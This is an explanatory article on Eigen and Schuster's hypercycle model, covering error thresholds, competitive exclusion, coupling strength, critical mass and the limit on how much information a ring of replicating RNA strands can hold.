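# Hypercycles, error thresholds and mutually reinforcing drives

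## What is an error threshold, and why is it a problem?

The hypercycle is a theoretical model from research on the origin of life. It describes a ring of self-copying molecules, each of which speeds up the copying of the next. The German chemist Manfred Eigen proposed it in 1971 and developed it over the following years with the Austrian chemist Peter Schuster. The general question behind it is whether things that would each disappear alone can persist by supporting one another.

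Eigen and Schuster asked this about RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA that, on a widely held view, carried hereditary information before there were cells. The same question can be asked about learned dispositions, which are tendencies to act in a certain way that a learner acquires through training and that further training can strengthen or erase. Perhaps several dispositions could maintain one another even if continued training would gradually erase any one of them alone.

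An RNA molecule that is copied too inaccurately disappears among its own faulty copies, however useful it is. The error threshold is the copying accuracy below which this happens.

The word "drift" has two meanings in this subject. For a learned disposition, it means erosion by continued training or noise, and the counterpart in RNA is mutation. In population genetics, "genetic drift" means the random rise and fall of a type's numbers in a small population, though "chance fluctuation" is a clearer name for this. The error threshold comes from mutation and would exist even in an infinitely large population, where chance fluctuation averages out.

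### Replicators and their faulty copies

A replicator is anything that multiplies and passes its differences on to its copies. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, add that some of those differences must affect how well the copies survive or reproduce. RNA qualifies because of how it copies. Each strand is a string made up of four kinds of chemical letter, A, U, G and C. A pairs with U and G with C, so loose letters can line up along a strand and join into a complementary strand, which then serves as the template for a new strand like the original.

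This works for any order of letters. Eigen (1971) concluded in *Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* that a strand with a wrong letter (a mutation) is therefore as good a mould as a correct one, so the next copy has the mistake too. Proteins have no such general copying mechanism, which is one reason the argument is about RNA.

Selection begins once something limits the total number of strands. Types that copy faster than average then make up a growing share of the total. This raises the average, so types that were once above it fall below it.

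The copying accuracy, Q, is the probability that a copy of the whole replicator is correct. If Q is less than 1, the correct sequence always has faulty copies around it, which Eigen compared to the tail of a comet. The simplest treatment groups all the faulty copies into a single class, the error tail, which does no useful work. Eigen called the correct "master" sequence and its mutants together a quasispecies.

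### The condition for survival

Suppose that the correct sequence copies at rate A_w and every faulty copy at a lower rate A_m. Let x_w and x_m be the shares of the two classes in a population of constant size, so that x_w + x_m = 1. Szilágyi and colleagues write the model as two equations:

dx_w/dt = x_w (Q·A_w − Φ)

dx_m/dt = x_m (A_m − Φ) + (1 − Q)·A_w·x_w

A fraction Q of the copies that the correct sequence produces stay in its own class. The remaining 1 − Q join the error tail, which also copies itself. Φ is a rate of removal, equal for both classes, that holds the total constant. Adding the equations and setting the sum to zero gives Φ = A_w·x_w + A_m·x_m, which is the average copying rate. Putting this back into the first equation, with x_m = 1 − x_w, leaves one equation for the correct sequence:

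dx_w/dt = x_w [Q·A_w − A_m − (A_w − A_m)·x_w]

When the correct sequence is rare, the last term in the bracket is negligible, and the sequence spreads only if

Q·A_w > A_m.

If the condition holds, the population settles where the bracket is zero, with the correct sequence at a share of (Q·A_w − A_m)/(A_w − A_m). *Bifurcations and Phase Transitions in the Origins of Life* (Solé and De Domenico, 2025) derives the same share in other notation. If the condition fails, the only steady state is x_w = 0. The error threshold is therefore Q = A_m/A_w.

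Suppose the correct sequence copies ten times as fast as the tail of mutants. If half its copies are correct, it makes up about 44% of the population. If a fifth are correct, its share is 11%. Once nine copies in ten are faulty, it disappears, even though each correct strand still copies ten times as fast as any rival. Its survival depends on how fast it produces more correct strands, and at that point it does so no faster than the tail produces more mutants.

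The condition does not include the sequence's function. The sequence may be the only strand in the pond that does something valuable, but this affects its survival only if it raises the sequence's own copying rate or accuracy relative to the tail's.

The two-class model omits the terms for strand breakdown in Eigen's original formula, which cancel if correct and faulty strands break down equally fast. It also ignores the rare faulty copy that mutates back into the correct sequence. Ignoring these back mutations hardly matters for long strands, and Campos, Fontanari and Stadler, in *Error propagation in the hypercycle*, make the omission exact by letting the strand length grow without limit while Q stays fixed. When strands have finite length, a small amount of the correct sequence survives past the threshold, though selection no longer maintains it.

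Eigen argued that copying can be too accurate, because perfect copying would give selection no new variants to act on. The best accuracy for further evolution lies just above the threshold, where the sequence produces as many variants as it can while still surviving.

### How long a message can be

Q describes a whole strand, but chemistry sets the chance of error letter by letter. Let μ be the probability of a wrong letter at any one position, independent of the other positions. A copy of L letters is correct only if every letter is, so

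Q = (1 − μ)^L,

which for small μ is close to e^(−μL). The survival condition becomes e^(−μL) > A_m/A_w. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the greatest length that selection can maintain:

L < ln(A_w/A_m)/μ.

Szilágyi and colleagues work through an example with an error rate of 1% per letter, which they consider realistic for copying without efficient enzymes. They set ln(A_w/A_m) = 1, so the correct sequence copies about 2.7 times as fast as its mutants. The length limit is then 1/0.01, or 100 letters. At that length a copy contains one error on average, and about 37% of copies contain none.

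A better sequence does not help much, because the length limit depends on the logarithm of its rate advantage. Increasing the advantage tenfold, from 2.7-fold to 27-fold, adds only ln 10, about 2.3, to the numerator and raises the limit from 100 letters to 330. Cutting the error rate to a tenth would raise it from 100 to 1,000. To reach 1,000 letters at the original error rate, the correct sequence would have to copy some 22,000 times as fast as its mutants. More generally, *Adaptation in simple and complex fitness landscapes*, a review of such models, finds that at a fixed error rate per letter, the advantage must grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

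Because the logarithm varies so little, a rule of thumb often replaces the formula. In *On the origin of the translation system and the genetic code*, the rule is that the error rate times the genome's length must stay safely below one.

### Eigen's paradox

Eigen used measurements of how strongly short RNA strands bind to one another to estimate how accurate copying could have been before there were enzymes. He concluded that even under the best conditions, the accuracy per letter would on average hardly reach 0.99. It would be lower for A and U, and perhaps somewhat higher for G and C, which bind more tightly. He put the longest reproducible strand at 30 to 100 letters. Later estimates have stayed near the top of that range. *Hypercycle* (Szostak, Wasik and Blazewicz, 2016) gives about 100 for systems without enzymes.

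A sequence of 100 letters can specify very little. Modern cells use three letters for each amino acid in a protein, so 99 letters specify a chain of 33 amino acids, and most natural proteins are much larger. Transfer RNA, the small adaptor molecule that brings a single amino acid to the growing protein, is already 70 to 80 letters long. Specifying a molecular machine that copies RNA accurately would take far more than 100 letters.

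This creates a circular problem that biologists call Eigen's paradox. Only a long genome can encode the machinery for accurate copying, but without that machinery a long genome is lost among its mutant copies.

*Dynamics and stability in prebiotic information integration* divides attempts to break the circle into two groups. In one, a single replicator becomes longer and more accurate in small steps. *The fundamental units, processes and patterns of evolution* describes how this could happen. A mutation that makes the copying machinery more complex can become established if it improves accuracy by more than the larger machinery requires. The surplus accuracy leaves room for the next enlargement. By the formula above, a 100-letter replicator at its limit could add ten letters if its error rate fell from 1% to about 0.9%.

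That step looks modest, and the logic holds once a copier exists. But the first copier, however poor, has to fit within the length limit that applies without one. According to the same work on the fundamental units of evolution, the scheme resolves the paradox conceptually but not necessarily in practice.

The other group of proposals gives up on the single long strand and divides the message among several short ones.

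### Why short pieces do not simply coexist

Ten strands of 100 letters can hold as much information as one strand of 1,000, and each could be short enough to stay within its own error threshold. This would solve the problem of copying errors, but the strands would compete because they draw on the same supply of loose letters.

Take two replicators that grow in proportion to their own numbers at rates r_1 and r_2. After a time t, the ratio of their numbers is the starting ratio multiplied by e^((r_1 − r_2)t). Any difference in rate, however small, therefore compounds. If one copies at rate 1.00 and the other at 1.01, the faster has gained on the slower by a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 units of time. With a fixed total, Solé and De Domenico show that the faster replicator's share x_1 obeys

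dx_1/dt = (r_1 − r_2)·x_1·(1 − x_1),

which stops changing only when one of the two is gone. Unless the slower one starts alone, the faster one takes everything. Ecologists call this competitive exclusion. Exactly equal rates would leave the ratio where it began, but nothing would restore it after a disturbance, and a single mutation could end the tie.

A message split into competing pieces is lost. The piece that copies fastest wins, even if it is useless without the other nine, because selection favors fast copying regardless of what the pieces could do together.

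A quasispecies does not get round this problem, even though its master sequence and mutants persist side by side. The mutants persist only because the master keeps producing them, and they closely resemble it. Campos and colleagues point out that two separate quasispecies cannot coexist, except in a trivial case of exact equality. That rules out the combination one would want, a set of sequences different enough to specify different catalysts.

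Szilágyi and colleagues define a regulating factor as anything that affects a type's growth rate and that the type's own numbers affect in turn, such as a food supply that the type depletes. The number of types that coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number of regulating factors. If ten strands live on one common supply, they have only one regulating factor, so at most one strand can persist at equilibrium.

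A type that inhibits its own copying would have its own limiting factor. If its growth is proportional to the square root of its numbers, for instance, growth per strand rises as the type becomes rare, which protects it from exclusion. But the exponential divergence that eliminates useful pieces also allows a better sequence to replace a worse one, so a remedy has to keep the pieces together without preventing selection.

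### Is there always a threshold?

The derivation above assumed that the correct sequence copies at one rate and that all other sequences copy at a single lower rate, however many errors they contain. Biologists call the assignment of copying rates to sequences a fitness landscape. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) traces this simplified, single-peaked landscape to work by Schuster and Jörg Swetina, and notes that the threshold does not appear on at least some other landscapes.

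A gentle slope is one such landscape. In *Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013), each additional error lowers the growth rate by the same amount, and the calculations show no sharp transition as the mutation rate rises. Around a spike, a strand with ten errors copies as fast as a strand with one, so selection does nothing to stop errors from accumulating. On a slope, every further error slows copying, and the population moves down gradually. The perfect sequence still becomes rarer as copying gets less accurate, but it doesn't suddenly disappear at any particular accuracy.

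*A Population Genetic Approach to the Quasispecies Model* examines a smooth fitness peak for strands of 20 letters and finds that a broad peak can withstand higher error rates than a narrow one, and for some shapes has no threshold. Solé and De Domenico note that where many different sequences do the same job equally well, genetic information can persist at high mutation rates without being tied to any one sequence. In *Mutation–Selection Balance*, Hermisson, Redner and colleagues distinguish several definitions of an error threshold that coincide only in special cases, and say that "by no means all" models of mutation and selection show a threshold.

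Campos and colleagues mention a stronger version of the objection, that the threshold appears only in "pathological, discontinuous" landscapes and so poses no fundamental problem. That probably goes too far. A catalyst could conceivably stop working when almost any letter changes, and the spike is a fair approximation for such a molecule. Still, the figure of 100 letters depends on the landscape as well as the error rate.

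The objection does not remove the coexistence problem, which Campos and colleagues consider the more pervasive of the two because it comes from the form of the growth equations. Strands that multiply in proportion to their own numbers and share one limited supply will exclude one another whether the fitness landscape is sharply peaked or smooth. A smoother landscape may allow each piece of a message to be longer, but the pieces still cannot coexist unless the growth law changes. The hypercycle changes it by making each member's copying depend on how much of another member is present.

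## What is a hypercycle, and how does it hold its members together?

### From a loop of proteins to a ring of RNAs

In 1971 Eigen considered whether proteins or nucleic acids (RNA and DNA) could have organized themselves without the other. Nucleic acids pass on their mutations, but he thought they were too weak as catalysts to help one another much. Proteins are good catalysts, so one protein could help make a second, which helps make a third, and so on until the last helps make the first. Such a loop would grow as a whole, but it could hardly improve. If a faulty version of the first protein happened to be a better catalyst, it would speed up production of the next protein and, through the rest of the loop, of the ordinary first protein. Nothing in the loop makes the faulty version, so keeping the improvement would take a matching change at every step.

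Eigen's solution was to combine RNA and proteins. Each of several short RNAs encodes a protein that speeds up the copying of the next RNA. The last RNA's protein does the same for the first, which closes the ring. Each RNA already goes through a small cycle, from strand to complementary strand and back, and the proteins link these cycles into a larger one, the hypercycle. If a mutation makes one RNA easier for its helper protein to copy, that RNA passes the change on at once, and no other member has to change. Eigen saw the ring as a stage on the way to cells and thought its members would later move into an enclosure and join into a single long chain.

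Eigen worked out the theory with Schuster in three papers in 1977 and 1978, which became the book *The Hypercycle* in 1979. According to the publisher's description, a ring can arise among the mutants of a single quasispecies. Szostak and colleagues explain that this would make the first links easier to form, because a strand that helps one sequence is likely to help similar ones too.

The original version of the hypercycle requires machinery to translate RNA into proteins, which is awkward because specifying that machinery itself takes a good deal of information. This requirement no longer applied after 1982, when biologists learned that some RNAs are catalysts. In the later version, each RNA is both a template and a catalyst, and it helps the next RNA directly.

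Simpler arrangements do not hold the RNAs together as well. If one copying enzyme serves all the RNAs equally, they compete as before. If each RNA instead produces a helper for its own copying, a more common RNA gets more help and becomes more common still. Bratus, Drozhzhin and Yakushkina (2026) show in *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* that in this case only the type with the largest product of coupling strength and starting share survives.

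### How help passes round the ring

When copying is perfect, the equation for a ring of n members is

dx_i/dt = x_i(A_i + K_i·x_(i−1) − Φ).

Here x_i is member i's share of the population, and A_i is the rate at which it copies without help. The coupling strength K_i measures how much the preceding member raises that rate, and x_(i−1) is the preceding member's share. Because the ring is closed, member 1 gets its help from member n. Φ is again the average copying rate, above which a member's share grows, and it now includes the help:

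Φ = Σ x_i(A_i + K_i·x_(i−1)).

The equation contains the product x_i·x_(i−1) because a strand and its helper have to meet. If either is absent, the product is zero and the help has no effect. The unaided rate A_i matters most at the start, when all members are scarce and rarely meet. Eigen pointed out that a ring would be very unlikely to start without this unaided rate.

In a ring of three members with the same unaided rate, A cancels out. Suppose all coupling strengths are 1, and the shares are 60% for member 1, 30% for member 2 and 10% for member 3. Member 2 is helped by member 1, so its rate is 0.6. Member 3 is helped by member 2 and has a rate of 0.3, while member 1 is helped by member 3 and has a rate of only 0.1. The average rate, weighted by the shares, is 0.27, so member 2 grows quickly, member 3 grows slightly and member 1 shrinks. As member 2 becomes common, member 3 speeds up,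 and once member 3 is common, member 1 recovers. The surplus keeps moving round the ring and gets smaller each time, until each member has a third of the population.

The ring also compensates for a weak helper. At equilibrium all members copy at the same rate. If their unaided rates are equal, K_i·x_(i−1) must therefore be the same for every i, so a member that gives weaker help must be more common. If member 1 helps half as strongly as the other two, it settles at 50% and they at 25% each.

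The ring avoids competitive exclusion because each member's growth depends on a different member, so a single factor no longer regulates them all.

### Why small rings settle and large ones oscillate

When the members have equal unaided rates, their shares settle to a stable equilibrium in rings of two, three or four. In rings of five or more, the shares keep rising and falling indefinitely, in waves that travel round the ring.

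The reason is timing. When a small surplus travels as a wave round a ring of n members, each member is 360°/n behind its helper in the wave's cycle. With three members the gap is 120°, so when a member is above its equilibrium share, its helper is usually below its own, and the surplus shrinks. With five members the gap is 72°, so the helper is often above its equilibrium share at the same time as the member, and its extra help enlarges the surplus.

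Bratus and colleagues calculated that the wave grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to cos(360°/n), where n is the number of members. This is −0.5 for three members, 0 for four and about 0.31 for five, so the wave shrinks with three and grows with five. The calculation can't determine what happens with four, and a separate argument is needed to show that the ring settles. With four members, the oscillations die out so slowly that Eigen understandably thought in 1971 that they persisted.

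In the equations, even a large ring keeps all its members. Bratus and colleagues prove that each member's share eventually stays above some fixed positive level, and that its average over time equals its equilibrium value. But in a finite population, a positive share can amount to less than one strand. In a pool of 100,000 strands, a share of one in a million usually means that no strand is left.

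Campos and colleagues note that members' shares in large rings periodically fall very low, so chance fluctuations can drive a member extinct. Nothing else in the ring can make the lost member again. Its successor then gets no help and dwindles, which deprives the next member of help. If all members replicate at the same rate without help, this continues around the ring until only one remains.

This limits how much a hypercycle can help resolve Eigen's paradox. If each strand can have 100 letters and a reliable ring has four members, the total is 400 letters, which critics consider too few to encode the machinery for accurate copying. Campos and colleagues also suspect that the gain in information "may not be very impressive after all".

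### When members copy at different rates on their own

So far the members have had equal unaided copying rates. If one of them copies faster on its own, the help must be strong enough to overcome that advantage for the ring to hold together.

Solé and De Domenico study the smallest case, two replicators with unaided rates r_1 and r_2, where r_1 is the larger, and a coupling strength K in both directions. Since x_2 = 1 − x_1, their model reduces to

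dx_1/dt = x_1(1 − x_1)[r_1 − r_2 + K(1 − 2x_1)].

Without coupling, this is the earlier equation for competitive exclusion. With coupling, the bracket can reach zero at

x_1 = 1/2 + (r_1 − r_2)/(2K).

This is below 1, and the slower replicator therefore survives, only if K > r_1 − r_2.

When the slower replicator has almost disappeared, nearly every strand is one of its helpers, so it copies at r_2 + K. The faster replicator has almost no helpers and copies at r_1. The slower one recovers if r_2 + K is greater than r_1. In Solé and De Domenico's example, the rates are 0.3 and 0.2, so the slower replicator recovers when K is above 0.1. At K = 0.2 the faster replicator makes up 75% of the population, and at K = 0.5 it makes up 60%.

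The coupling strength in this model depends on how concentrated the strands are. If the pond becomes ten times as dilute, each strand meets its helper a tenth as often, but its unaided copying rate hardly changes, so dilution alone could turn a cooperating pair back into competitors.

Larger rings need stronger coupling. Campos and colleagues give one member an unaided rate of a and all the others a rate of 1. When copying is perfect, their formulas imply that all n members survive only if

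K > (n − 1)(a − 1).

If the fast member copies ten times as fast as the rest, a ring of two needs K above 9 to keep all its members, a ring of three needs K above 18, and a ring of four needs K above 27. When K falls below 27 in the ring of four, the member that helps the fast one disappears first, because the fast one needs the least help. This leaves an open chain of three members that begins with the fast one. Below 18 the chain has two members, and below 9 only the fast member is left.

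Unequal rates can also steady a ring of five, but only over a very narrow range of K. Campos and colleagues found that, with the same tenfold advantage, five members settled at K = 37 but oscillated at K = 40, and the ring needs K above 36 to exist at all. More generally, *The information capacity of hypercycles* (2008) finds that when members differ in their unaided rates, competition inside the ring reduces the number it can hold.

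### Faster than exponential growth

A population of ordinary replicators grows exponentially while food is plentiful, so it doubles in a fixed time. A hypercycle grows faster because, as its members become more numerous, there are more strands to copy and more helpers for each strand. If the members keep their proportions, the total x follows dx/dt = q·x², where the constant q depends on the coupling strengths. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. This is called hyperbolic growth. Under this equation, the total becomes infinite after a finite time, 1/(q·x_0), where x_0 is the starting amount. In practice, the population runs out of some resource before then.

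In an interview with Web of Stories, Eigen gave viral infection as a natural example of a hypercycle. Inside the infected cell, the viral RNA and the enzyme molecules that copy it both increase in number, and for a short time growth is hyperbolic. Once all the enzyme molecules are occupied, copying continues at a constant rate.

Hyperbolic growth changes selection by favoring whatever is already common. Among ordinary replicators, a rare newcomer with a slightly higher growth rate eventually takes over if it survives its first few copyings. Two separate hypercycles with population shares C_1 and C_2 and qualities q_1 and q_2 grow at rates per strand of q_1·C_1 and q_2·C_2, so their starting shares matter as much as their quality. A newcomer with 1% of the population has to be more than 99 times as good as an established hypercycle with the other 99% to take over. A newcomer that is twice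 as good has to start with more than a third of the population.

Eigen's calculations show that the winner of a competition between rings depends heavily on their starting amounts, and he compared predicting it to betting on a horse race. In two of the calculations, a three-member ring competed with a four-member ring that began with a total of 6.5 units. The three-member ring won when it began with 5.76 units and lost when it began with 5.4.

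Szostak and colleagues call the result "once-for-ever" selection, because even a much better ring can almost never displace an established one. Eigen considered this an advantage. It could explain why all life uses essentially the same genetic code, and why its proteins use only one of the two mirror-image forms of amino acids. But the same effect also protects a mediocre ring that happened to form early.

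Members of a ring can still improve. Suppose a variant of member 3 gets help from member 2 and gives help to member 1, just as the original does. The variant and the original depend on the same helper, so their relative growth depends only on how well each uses that help. Bratus and colleagues show that whichever gets the stronger help replaces the other, even if it starts rare. One ring can displace another in a similar way if they share a member.

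Such a replacement can lower the ring's average copying rate, because whether a variant replaces the original does not depend on how much help it gives. Bratus and colleagues' claim that replacements can only raise the rate therefore does not follow from their result. In a ring of three with all coupling strengths equal to 1 and the same unaided rate for every member, help adds 1/3 to the average copying rate at equilibrium. A variant that receives help at strength 1.1 but gives it at only 0.5 still replaces the original, and the contribution of help then falls to about 0.26. A variant that gives no help at all is a parasite and can destroy the ring.

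### Helping to copy and helping to produce

In a hypercycle, one member helps another copy itself, whereas in an autocatalytic set, one member helps produce another from its component parts, whether or not a finished example already exists. People often apply the word "hypercycle" to any set of molecules that support one another in a circle. Szathmáry (2013), in *On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation*, objects that this confuses the two processes.

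A viral enzyme that copies RNA is an example of help with copying, since it needs an RNA to copy. Szathmáry's example of help with production is a set of short protein chains that Reza Ghadiri's group described in 1997. Each chain catalyzes the formation of another. The group first called its network hypercyclic and later withdrew the claim, but others kept repeating it. Szathmáry objects for the same reason to calling a 2012 RNA network a hypercycle.

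The equations show what is at stake. With two members, unlimited supplies and a rate constant k, they are:

| | Growth of member 2 | If member 2 is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hypercycle | dx_2/dt = k·x_1·x_2 | It stays lost |
| Autocatalytic set | dx_2/dt = k·x_1 | Member 1 produces it again |

An autocatalytic set grows exponentially as a whole, so it lacks the hypercycle's hyperbolic growth and the once-for-ever selection that comes with it. Theorems about one do not carry over to the other. Szathmáry compares confusing the two to mistaking momentum, which is proportional to velocity, for kinetic energy, which is proportional to velocity squared.

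The loop of proteins that Eigen rejected was an autocatalytic set, in which the other members determine what each protein will be. The loop can therefore restore a lost protein, but it also restores the old version when a better one appears. In a hypercycle, each member copies itself, so the hypercycle can keep a better version of a member but cannot replace a lost one.

### Chains, dense networks and double help

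In *The Hypercycle*, Eigen and Schuster (1978) concluded that, of the catalytic networks they studied, only hypercycles could keep the information stable and let it evolve further, though later work qualifies this conclusion.

In an open chain, member 1 helps member 2, member 2 helps member 3, and so on, but the last member helps nobody. The chain fails if all members would copy at the same rate without help, because member 1 gets no help and falls behind. The chain can persist if member 1 copies faster than the others on its own. With perfect copying, it needs the same minimum coupling strength as the ring.

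With four members, a tenfold advantage for member 1 and K = 90, the formulas of Campos and colleagues give the first three members of a chain 10% each and the last 70%. Closing the chain into a ring changes the shares to 27.5% each and 17.5%, and raises the average copying rate from 10 to almost 26, but both arrangements keep all four members. Chains of more than four members oscillate much as rings do, and Campos and colleagues consider them about as good as rings at that kind of coexistence. The ring's advantage appears when copying is inaccurate and coupling is strong.

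A network in which every member helps every other is sturdier than a ring, in which each member helps only the next. If all coupling strengths are equal and all members grow at the same rate unaided, each member receives help K(1 − x_i), where K is the coupling strength and x_i is the member's share of the population. A member therefore gets more help as it becomes rarer, and all the shares return to 1/n without lasting oscillations, however many members there are. If one member disappears, the others still help one another. But a network of ten members needs 90 helping relations, compared with ten in a ring, and Campos and colleagues consider the ring more realistic.

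Between these extremes are rings in which each member is helped by the two members just before it. Bratus and colleagues call such a ring a second-order hypercycle when the two kinds of help multiply, so that a member needs both helpers at once. They show that, among these rings with an odd number of members from five up, a ring of five settles and larger ones are unstable. Five is one more member than the simple ring allows, but the members depend more on each other, because losing one deprives two others of help.

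If the two kinds of help are added together, each helper is of some use without the other. *Mathematical Model of Evolution of Non-Degenerate Replicator Systems* (2026) calls a ring with two helpers per member a "bi-hypercycle" and cites a proof that it keeps all its members when their number is odd and at least five. In numerical experiments it behaves much like the simple ring, although the authors know of no proof that it has a stable repeating cycle.

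Additive help also makes the loss of a member less serious. Suppose all unaided rates are equal, all coupling strengths are equal, and a ring of five loses member 5. Member 2 now gets help only from member 1, while member 3 gets help from both 1 and 2, so member 3 always outgrows member 2, which disappears as well. The remaining members, 1, 3 and 4, form an ordinary ring of three, which is stable.

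## Does mutual support really move the error threshold?

Eigen and Schuster proposed the hypercycle in response to the error threshold, but most of the founding papers assumed that every copy is correct, as Campos and colleagues noted in 2000. Under that assumption one can show that several replicators coexist, but not that helping each other lets them survive more copying errors. It is still common to leave out copying errors, as Solé and De Domenico do in their equations for the hypercycle, under the heading "Hypercycles: beyond the error threshold".

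Short strands are easier to copy correctly whether or not they help one another, so the question is whether the help itself lowers the accuracy each strand needs.

Some earlier models included errors. One approach treated mutation as a small disturbance of the error-free equations, which makes the results hard to compare with those for a single replicator. Other models had an error tail, but mostly for networks in which every member helps every other. Campos and colleagues added an error tail to a model of the ring.

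### Adding copying errors to the ring

Let x_e be the share of the error tail and A_e its copying rate. With the same coupling strength K throughout, the equations are

dx_i/dt = x_i[Q(A_i + K·x_(i−1)) − Φ]

dx_e/dt = x_e(A_e − Φ) + (1 − Q)·Σ x_i(A_i + K·x_(i−1)).

The accuracy Q now multiplies a member's whole copying rate, both the unaided part and the part due to help. The remaining fraction of copies, 1 − Q, goes into the tail, whose strands neither give nor receive help.

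The simplest test of mutual support is a ring whose members have no other advantage. In *The information capacity of hypercycles*, Silvestre and Fontanari set every unaided copying rate to 1, including the tail's. Without help, a correct strand would copy no faster than its mutants, so its error threshold would be Q = 1 and any error rate above zero would eventually eliminate it. If the ring survives at a lower Q, mutual support must be the reason.

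At an equilibrium with every member present, all members have the same share x. Each one produces correct copies at the rate Q(1 + Kx), and this must equal the average copying rate Φ. The n members each copy at 1 + Kx and the tail copies at 1, so the average is

Φ = 1 + nKx².

Setting the two equal gives

nKx² − KQx + 1 − Q = 0.

A quadratic equation has real solutions only if its discriminant is not negative. Here that means

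KQ² ≥ 4n(1 − Q),

which is the survival condition for the ring.

In a ring of four with K = 100, a strand surrounded entirely by its helpers would copy 101 times as fast as one without help. The condition holds down to a Q of about 0.33, so the ring persists even when about two copies out of three are faulty, although none of its members could survive alone at any error rate above zero. In this sense, mutual support does move the threshold by a large amount.

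The members in this model can also copy themselves without help. Campos and colleagues worked out the case in which members cannot copy themselves unaided but the tail still copies at a rate of 1. The limit becomes Q = 2√(n/K) − n/K, or 0.36 for the same ring, so unaided copying contributes little to the ring's tolerance of errors.

### Critical mass and sudden collapse

When the ring more than meets the survival condition, the quadratic has two solutions, and only the larger is stable. For the ring of four with K = 100 and Q = 0.5, the solutions are shares of about 11.4% and 1.1% per member.

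When the members start with equal shares, those shares grow if they lie between these values and shrink if they lie outside them. At 0.5% each, a member produces correct copies at a rate of 0.75, while the average copying rate is 1.01, so its share shrinks. At 5%, the rates are 3 and 2, so the share grows. At 15%, they are 8 and 10, so the share shrinks back towards 11.4%. The lower solution is the critical mass. If the members start below it, the coalition dies out, even though a stable higher level exists.

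A very rare member hardly ever meets its helper, so it copies at nearly the same rate as the tail. But half its copies are faulty, so its share shrinks, and it gives less help to the next member. In a pond of 100,000 strands, a critical mass of 1.1% means about 1,100 copies of each member, which some other process must supply before the ring can sustain itself.

The 1.1% figure applies when the members are equally common. If one member is close to extinction, the ring can die out even when the others are well above that level, because the scarce member interrupts the support around the ring.

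As copying becomes less accurate, the stable level falls and the critical mass rises:

| Copying accuracy Q | Stable share per member | Critical mass per member |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 11.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.35 | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| 0.328 | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| below 0.328 | none | none |

At the threshold, the two levels meet and disappear. The four members together still make up about 16% of the population, but a slight further loss of accuracy sends them all to zero. A single replicator with a fixed rate advantage instead declines smoothly to zero as accuracy falls.

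The sudden collapse is also hard to reverse. In the symmetric ring, a population made up only of the error tail is stable at every Q below 1, so restoring the old accuracy after a collapse does not bring the ring back unless something also raises its members above the critical mass.

Just below the threshold, extinction can take a long time. Puig, Farré and colleagues (2018), in *Bifurcation Gaps in Asymmetric and High-Dimensional Hypercycles*, describe a "ghost" of the vanished equilibrium, near which the population lingers before it dies out. In the ring of four, suppose Q is 0.327 instead of 0.328. When the members are at about 4% each, every strand copies about five times per unit of time, yet the members' shares fall by less than half a percent, so the ring would look stable over a short period. Puig and colleagues mention that the delay could act as a kind of memory and help a hypercycle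 survive temporarily poor conditions.

Critical mass and abrupt collapse also occur outside the ring. In *Lag-Induced Critical Transitions to Extinction in Replicating Systems*, Turner, Crespo and colleagues (2026) found both in a model of a virus whose RNA encodes the enzyme that copies it. In their simplest version, x is the amount of RNA and y the amount of enzyme, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and both decay at a rate ε. With ε = 0.25, the stable level of RNA is about 0.65 and the unstable one about 0.10. The two levels merge at 0.33 when ε reaches one third, and at higher ε the virus always dies out.

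Their main result is that a delay before new enzyme can copy anything enlarges the range of starting levels that lead to extinction, without changing the equilibria. The delay arises because the enzyme first has to fold and reach the right place. In one calculation with a fuller model, which includes mutants, the virus survived when the enzyme worked at once but died out when the delay was 25 units of time, with the same starting point and mutation rate.

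The reason is clearest when the virus starts with no enzyme, because the RNA then decays throughout the delay without being copied. With ε = 0.25 and a delay of 10 units, only about 8% of the original RNA is left when copying begins. Turner and colleagues argue that the same could happen in a hypercycle whose help arrives late. If so, even strong help might not save a ring whose members fall below their critical mass before the help takes effect.

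### Is it the ring that tolerates errors?

With n = 1, the survival condition describes a single replicator that helps its own kind. When K = 100, this replicator survives down to a Q of about 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the ring of four, so it tolerates considerably more copying errors.

Dividing the survival condition by n shows why:

(K/n)·Q² ≥ 4(1 − Q).

A ring of four with K = 100 has exactly the same threshold as a self-helper with K = 25. Every correct copy of a self-helper can help every other, but in a ring of four only a quarter of the correct strands can help any given member. The ring also needs a larger critical mass, 4.4% of the population in total at Q = 0.5, compared with about 1% for the self-helper.

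Density-dependent growth, in which each strand copies faster when its helpers are common, is what lets strands survive despite errors. A ring grows this way, but so does a replicator that helps itself, and the ring benefits less.

The ring's advantage is that it keeps different members together. *Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Approach to the Population Dynamics of Early Replicators* shows that self-helpers exclude one another, because the only equilibrium that includes two competing types is unstable.

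The hypercycle thus lets its members coexist, but it tolerates fewer errors as a result. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much information the members hold in total.

### How much information can a ring hold?

The survival condition sets the lowest accuracy for each strand, and the error rate per letter turns that into a length. Using the approximation Q = e^(−μL), with μ = 0.01 and K = 100, the longest possible strands are:

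| Members | Lowest Q | Letters per member | Letters in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (helps itself) | 0.18 | 171 | 171 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 140 | 281 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 111 | 446 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 77 | 769 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 19 | 1,882 |

A ring of four can hold 446 letters, more than two and a half times as many as the self-helper. That is also well above the 100-letter limit for a single unaided strand that copies 2.7 times as fast as its mutants at the same error rate.

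Each added member contributes less than the one before. It leaves a smaller share of helpers for everyone, so all the members have to be copied more accurately, and for that they have to be shorter. Solving the survival condition for n gives the largest possible number of members:

n = KQ²/[4(1 − Q)].

When the strands are very short, Q is close to 1 and 1 − Q is close to μL. The formula then becomes n ≈ K/(4μL), or

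nL ≈ K/(4μ).

The total therefore approaches a fixed limit as the ring gains members, which is 2,500 letters in the example. Silvestre and Fontanari point out that a similar limit applies to replicators enclosed together in vesicles, and conclude that the approach of dividing information among coexisting strands needs to be reconsidered.

The cap is less severe than the limit on a single strand in that it rises in proportion to K instead of with its logarithm. But a ring gets near the cap only if it has a great many very short strands. A ring of a hundred 19-letter strands would oscillate violently, and it is hard to see how a strand that short could catalyze a hundredfold speedup in copying.

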